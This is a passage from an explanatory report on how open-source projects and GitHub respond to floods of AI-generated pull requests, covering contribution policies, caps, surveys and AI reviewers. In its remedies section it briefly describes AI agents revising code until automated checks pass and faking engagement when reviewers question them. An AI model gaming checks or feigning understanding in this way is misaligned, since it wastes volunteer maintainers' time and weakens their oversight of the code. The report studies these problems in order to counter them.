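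The last two principles concern outsiders. The first is that authorities should let a community make its own rules. Hosting platforms should therefore give maintainers control over what comes in, and employers should make their programmers follow the rules of the projects they contribute to. The second is that larger bodies should handle problems that no single project can solve, such as agents that open huge pull requests without explanation. Baltes and colleagues suggest that software foundations collect measurements across projects, with funding from the companies that rely on them. A hosting platform can also make rules for all its projects at once. Vanderose and colleagues report that Codeberg, an alternative to GitHub, recently changed its terms of service to ban contributions written by language models.

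The fifth principle is the hardest to apply to software. Ostrom's villagers needed the same pasture the next year, so they had reason to heed a warning. Most people whose requests Click flagged as slop sent only one, so few came back to receive a second, heavier penalty. The proposals suit regular contributors and company teams better than one-time contributors. They also have not been tested together, and Baltes and colleagues ask any project that adopts them to measure review effort and defects before and after.

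### What projects have put in writing

Most of GitHub's popular projects still have no visible rule on AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports a search of the contribution guidelines of 1,000 of GitHub's most popular active repositories, which found 118 AI policies. Of these, 60 welcome AI-assisted contributions, 32 permit them and 26 discourage or forbid them. Sixty of the 118 policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 88 require a person to oversee the work. The search would have missed rules that a project keeps somewhere unusual.

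The figure for disclosure is slightly too high because Hora and Robbes count Electron among the projects that require it, although Electron's policy only encourages it. Other policies apply only to "significant" or "substantial" use of AI, so a contributor whose agent wrote 12 of 40 lines can't easily tell whether they apply.

Ghostty has one of the stricter policies that still allow AI. Contributors must name the tool, say how much of the work it did, and be able to explain the change and its effect on the rest of the program without AI's help. Someone the project trusts must also vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. This vouching system is closer to Ostrom's idea of a boundary than the form is, because it restricts who may use reviewers' time.

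According to Afroz and colleagues, Linux kernel developers who use AI add an "Assisted-by" line to the change, and a person must sign off on the change and take legal responsibility for it. The line helps anyone who later investigates a flaw, but it doesn't reduce the number of changes. To deal with duplicate security reports, the kernel's maintainers have directed AI-generated reports away from the private list. If those reports go to a public list instead, people can see what others have already reported.

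Some projects have gone much further. In January 2026, tldraw stopped accepting outside code, while the game engine Godot later tried to keep newcomers but exclude most AI. In *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), published on June 30, the Godot Foundation announced that people must write all substantial code themselves. They may use AI for minor tasks such as code completion if they disclose it, but they may not use it to write messages to maintainers, except for machine translation. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before starting a new feature or a major code reorganization.

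The Godot Foundation admits that it was short of reviewers before AI and had managed to ignore the problem. Its main argument for the ban is that volunteers put up with tedious reviews because their comments may teach a future maintainer, and they lose that reward if the contributor just pastes the comments into a chatbot. This argument would hold even if the AI's code were excellent. The makers of GameMaker, another game engine, adopted the same guidelines on December 1, according to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026).

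The two projects with the most flagged requests both have written AI policies, though the policies differ. Transformers welcomes AI-assisted contributions if people coordinate and verify them, but it has turned away first-time contributors who used AI. Click has rejected a request on the grounds that the project doesn't allow generative AI at all. The high totals suggest that many contributors either don't read such rules or don't follow them, but they don't show that the rules failed, since both projects may have written their rules in response to slop.

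Disclosure has the same weakness. Vanderose and colleagues found that only 13.9% of contributors whose pull requests were flagged disclosed AI use at the outset, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These figures can't be read as compliance rates, because some of the projects didn't ask for disclosure and some of the contributors may not have used AI. Maintainers may also have been less inclined to flag people who disclosed AI use. But curl asked about AI use on its security report form, and soon stopped getting honest answers.

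Contributors have good reason to hide their use of AI. The eye-tracking experiment suggested that admitting it can lead to slower, more suspicious review, and in a project that bans AI, the admission is grounds for rejection. Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, tries to remove this incentive by promising not to penalize AI use. The promise helps with honest contributors, but they were probably not the main problem.

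### What GitHub's limits can do

In 2026, GitHub gave maintainers several ways to restrict contributions. In February, GitHub (2026) let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have write access to the repository. On June 17, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests a non-collaborator can have open in a repository at once. On June 29, GitHub (2026) let projects allow only collaborators to open issues. Since August, organizations have been able to apply one cap to all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

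A contributor who reaches the limit can't open another request until a maintainer merges or closes one of theirs, or the contributor closes one. Requests that the contributor's AI agent opens count toward the limit, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt people they trust by adding them to a list, which gives them no other powers.

The cap limits how many requests a person can have waiting at once, not how many they can send over time. With a cap of two, a person can send eight requests a day if maintainers reject their slop after six hours, but only one a week if their careful fixes each wait two weeks for a proper review. The cap could therefore restrain careful people more than careless ones, unless maintainers use the exemption list or ban repeat offenders.

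A cap on each author's open requests also does little about large numbers of people who send one request each. Judging by the averages that Vanderose and colleagues report, about two-thirds of the 1,786 flagged requests were the author's first flagged request to that project. A cap would have let these through unless the author already had other requests open. It would help more against prolific senders. One sent 52 flagged requests, though possibly across several projects.

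GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who are satisfied with the limits. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew describes enthusiastic users who submitted many pull requests that needed nearly identical review, the problem a cap suits best. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says the cap has made reviewers want to review again. Motivation matters when reviewers are volunteers, and measuring review hours would not capture it.

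However, GitHub chose the testimonials to promote its own feature. The post gives no figures for review time, waiting time or merge rates before and after the cap. It also seems to date from the cap's first days, since it lists the restriction on opening issues as still in development. Unless these maintainers had early access, they had used the cap for less than two weeks.

The number of flagged slop requests stopped rising in June, the month the cap was introduced. It's unclear whether the cap was the cause, because the data don't include which projects used it, and if only a few did, it couldn't have had much effect on the total. A useful test would compare projects that set a cap with similar projects that didn't, and track both review hours and what happened to newcomers' requests.

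The effect must also depend on the limit a project chooses, which can be anything from 1 to 1,000. The developers of GRASS, a program for analyzing maps and geographic data, set theirs at 20. Choinière (2026) explains in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* that they wanted to guard against a flood of pull requests from one person or a hijacked account without bothering existing contributors. Few people will notice a limit that high.

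GitHub acknowledges that a cap in each repository doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects, and it was exploring controls that would work across them. Only the platform can see that pattern, because each project's maintainers see a single request from an apparent newcomer.

### What maintainers say they would adopt

To study remedies, Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers in 2026. Most had more than four years' experience and came from projects with over 100 contributors. The researchers drew 11 remedies from the interviews, estimated how much effort each would take, and asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one in their own projects.

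| Remedy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated checks | Low | 73% |
| Closing requests that raise obvious red flags, without review | Low | 71% |
| Making contributors show that they understand their changes | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring people to disclose AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
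| Flagging risky requests by signals such as size or account age | Medium | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's plan before the code, or instead of it | High | 43% |
| Requiring a verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting of requests more widely | High | 34% |

Average support falls as effort rises, from 69% for low-effort remedies to 62% for medium-effort ones and 41% for the rest. People with no time to spare prefer measures that take little time, so the survey is better evidence of what projects can manage than of what works. Sharing the work more widely has the least support, although it is the only listed remedy that directly adds people. A project that is short of reviewers will also struggle to find volunteers for the sorting.

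Automated checks, the most popular remedy, may not stop much slop. Maintainers cited a failed build in rejecting only 42 of the requests flagged as slop, and missing evidence of testing in rejecting 67. They objected more often that a change made no sense or had no value, which an ordinary automated check can't detect. Projects may close requests that fail the checks without calling them slop, so these figures probably understate what the checks already catch. But an agent can run the checks and keep revising until they pass.

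How well the second remedy works depends on which red flags a project picks. One interviewee's project automatically rejects huge rewrites that nobody approved beforehand. Honest contributors can easily avoid breaking this rule, and it spares reviewers the requests that take longest to read. Another interviewee closes anything that looks AI-generated, which is a much less reliable sign.

Afroz and colleagues have more hope for what they call proof of engagement. They compare slop to a denial-of-service attack, in which defenders try to keep a server running while they filter its traffic. One defense is to make every visitor complete a small task that takes little effort once but a great deal when repeated a million times. Maintainers could similarly ask contributors why the change is needed, which alternatives they tried and why those failed. Someone who has spent an evening on the problem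 can answer these questions in five minutes.

An AI agent can also answer a reviewer's questions, perhaps more fluently than a person. Afroz and colleagues expect agents to have more trouble keeping up the pretense through discussion and several rounds of revision, but don't say how soon agents will learn to. Each extra round also takes the reviewer's time. A live walkthrough is harder to fake but takes even longer, so Baltes and colleagues would normally reserve it for first-time contributors and people whose earlier work had errors or unexplained changes.

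### Judging newcomers by their accounts

A maintainer who can't read every request may decide based on who sent it. Vanderose and colleagues found that maintainers cited the author's profile in 82 of the flagged requests and bots did so in 12. Together with the requests that maintainers or bots rejected merely for looking AI-generated, these make up at most about 15% of the total. But maintainers often gave no reason, and some of those decisions may have been based on the same impressions.

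The bot that judged profiles for the Transformers project looked for warning signs such as a new GitHub account and an unusually high number of repositories copied within 24 hours. Every beginner on GitHub has a new account, but someone who copies fifty projects in a day probably hasn't studied any of them, so the copying is better evidence of low effort.

In its post about the cap, GitHub said it planned to exempt people automatically based on their account's age or a merged request in the same project. These exemptions arrived on October 28, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article. The article objects that such filters put the burden on newcomers. It suggests that maintainers instead rely on faults they can check without knowing who sent the request, such as a failed build, a duplicate, missing tests,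 or work on an issue that belongs to someone else.

This would be fairer, but those four faults account for only about 200 of the maintainers' decisions in the flagged requests. Someone who knows the project still has to read a change to judge whether it is pointless. Writing a checkable reason for every rejection would also take time, and maintainers took shortcuts to save time.

Rejecting requests from new accounts can harm a project even when account age is an informative signal. Suppose a project receives 100 requests from new accounts and 80 are slop. Reading them all at half an hour each takes 50 hours and yields 20 good changes. A tired maintainer would sensibly refuse them all. But the 20 people behind the good changes may include someone who would have been reviewing other people's work in five years. The maintainer saves the 50 hours immediately, while the project's maintainers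 discover the loss much later, if at all. Afroz and colleagues call this a rigidity trap.

The new exemptions harm newcomers less than this example suggests, because those who don't qualify can still open requests up to the cap. Refusing newcomers outright, or requiring someone to vouch for them, is much harsher. Vouching favors people who already know somebody in the project, and a student in a country with few open-source developers may not know anyone to ask.

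Godot's rule is a reasonable compromise. New contributors can still fix bugs and improve documentation, which is how many people learned a project before AI. The rule also counts merged pull requests, which are a better guide to a contributor than the age of an account. But people may rush out four trivial fixes to pass the threshold, which would give reviewers more of the small, low-value changes they already complain about.

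A good record can also mislead. One Reddit user quoted by Afroz and colleagues warned that some people build realistic GitHub profiles so that they can later slip malicious code into software that others depend on. Such an attacker will have an old account and a few merged pull requests, so maintainers who use contributors' records to decide which requests to read first should still review every request with the same care.

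It is hard to tell how many genuine newcomers such filters turn away, because a maintainer's label doesn't record whether the author was a beginner, a careless expert or an unattended agent. Newcomers' merge rate had already fallen in 2025, before GitHub introduced any of these controls. Projects can at least make mistakes easy to correct. Electron's bot invites people to resubmit if it has closed their pull request in error. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that asks people to post a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested the change, which a beginner can do in a minute.

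### Whether AI can do the reviewing

All these rules ration human review, so they would be unnecessary if AI could review the code instead. The case for this is stronger than many maintainers acknowledge. People read code to find faults, to keep it understandable for whoever works on it next, and to decide whether the project wants the change. An AI reviewer can look for faults in any number of changes at any hour. If agents also maintain the program, it matters less whether humans find the code readable. A maintainer can then use a short description and a demonstration to decide whether the project wants the change, without reading the code. Programmers already work this way with compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions that hardly anyone reads.

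A project could also require contributors to run an AI reviewer at their own expense and fix what it finds before submitting. This would shift the time and expense of review from the project to the person who gains from the change.

At the company with the "2x mandate", people already review a smaller share of changes than they used to, and quality has not dropped suddenly. But in public projects, people began reviewing most of agents' merged requests between mid-2025 and early 2026, even though the agents had improved.

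Baltes and colleagues reply that total review time will keep growing with the number of contributions as long as a human has to check or approve any part of each one. The total can still fall, however, if the time per contribution shrinks faster than the number of contributions grows. GitHub reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026. For total review time to stay level, a 30-minute review would have had to shrink to about eight minutes. The number of reviewers has presumably grown too, so a smaller reduction would have kept each reviewer's workload level.

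If the number of requests keeps growing, even quick approvals become a burden. At two minutes each, 30 requests a day take an hour, and 240 take a full working day. At that point the maintainer has to stop approving each change individually or limit the number of requests.

The savings also depend heavily on what the AI does. Suppose a project receives 100 requests a week, each takes half an hour to review, and a quarter are slop, as respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey estimated. Using AI to filter out slop would save at most 12.5 of the 50 hours, because maintainers would still have to review the other 75 requests. If they trusted AI to check the code and spent only five minutes on each request, the work would take a little over eight hours. So AI removes the bottleneck only if people also stop reading most of the good changes.

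Many practitioners aren't ready to trust AI reviewers, even as a first filter. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48% said they were likely to use them this way, and 39% said they were unlikely to. The share who called adoption very unlikely, 23%, was the highest for any remedy with a full breakdown. One interviewee thought that language models were very poor at detecting the work of other language models. An AI reviewer can find faults in a change without knowing who wrote it, but it may miss the same faults as the author. If the agent that writes code misses one fault in ten and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of those, one in a hundred gets through. If the reviewer misses the same faults as the agent, one in ten still gets through.

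The tools available in 2026 mostly offer advice and leave the decision to people. In August, GitHub extended Copilot's automated review to very large pull requests and those opened by bots, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). GitHub also has a security scanner, but its findings can't block a merge and it doesn't run on pull requests from forks, according to *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). Strangers usually contribute through forks, so the scanner skips most of the pull requests that trouble volunteer maintainers.

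GitHub also warns that Copilot's reviewer can miss real problems and report false ones, so somebody has to check its comments. If it leaves six comments and each takes two minutes to assess, it has to save the human reviewer more than 12 minutes elsewhere to be worth using. The accuracy of AI tools' findings can vary a lot, as the two scans of curl's code showed.

Research on AI reviewers is mixed. The study of Copilot's automated reviewer found that it improved efficiency but left people with more reviewing to do, and *Level Up!* found no relief for developers who reviewed with AI. People still made the decisions in both studies, so neither shows what would happen if AI made them. The models have also improved quickly, and a tool that saved no time in 2025 may save a lot now.

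AI reviewers differ from compilers in ways that better models won't fully remove. Programmers can say exactly what a compiler should do, and they can blame it when it does something else. But people reviewing a pull request often disagree about what the program should do, and an AI reviewer can only compare the code with somebody's description of the intended behavior. An AI reviewer also can't take responsibility for a mistake. The Godot Foundation requires a human to approve every change partly for this reason, and the kernel requires a human signature, but a maintainer who approves 240 changes a day would be responsible for them in name only.

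Baltes and colleagues would let a tool act without human review once a project has measured its error rate, including the useful contributions it wrongly rejects, and found it acceptable. Their example is closing duplicate reports, which is a sensible place to start because a wrongly closed report is easy to reopen and the Linux kernel's security team had far too many duplicates in May. A project could then let the tool handle spelling corrections and other low-risk changes, and leave changes to the login system until last.
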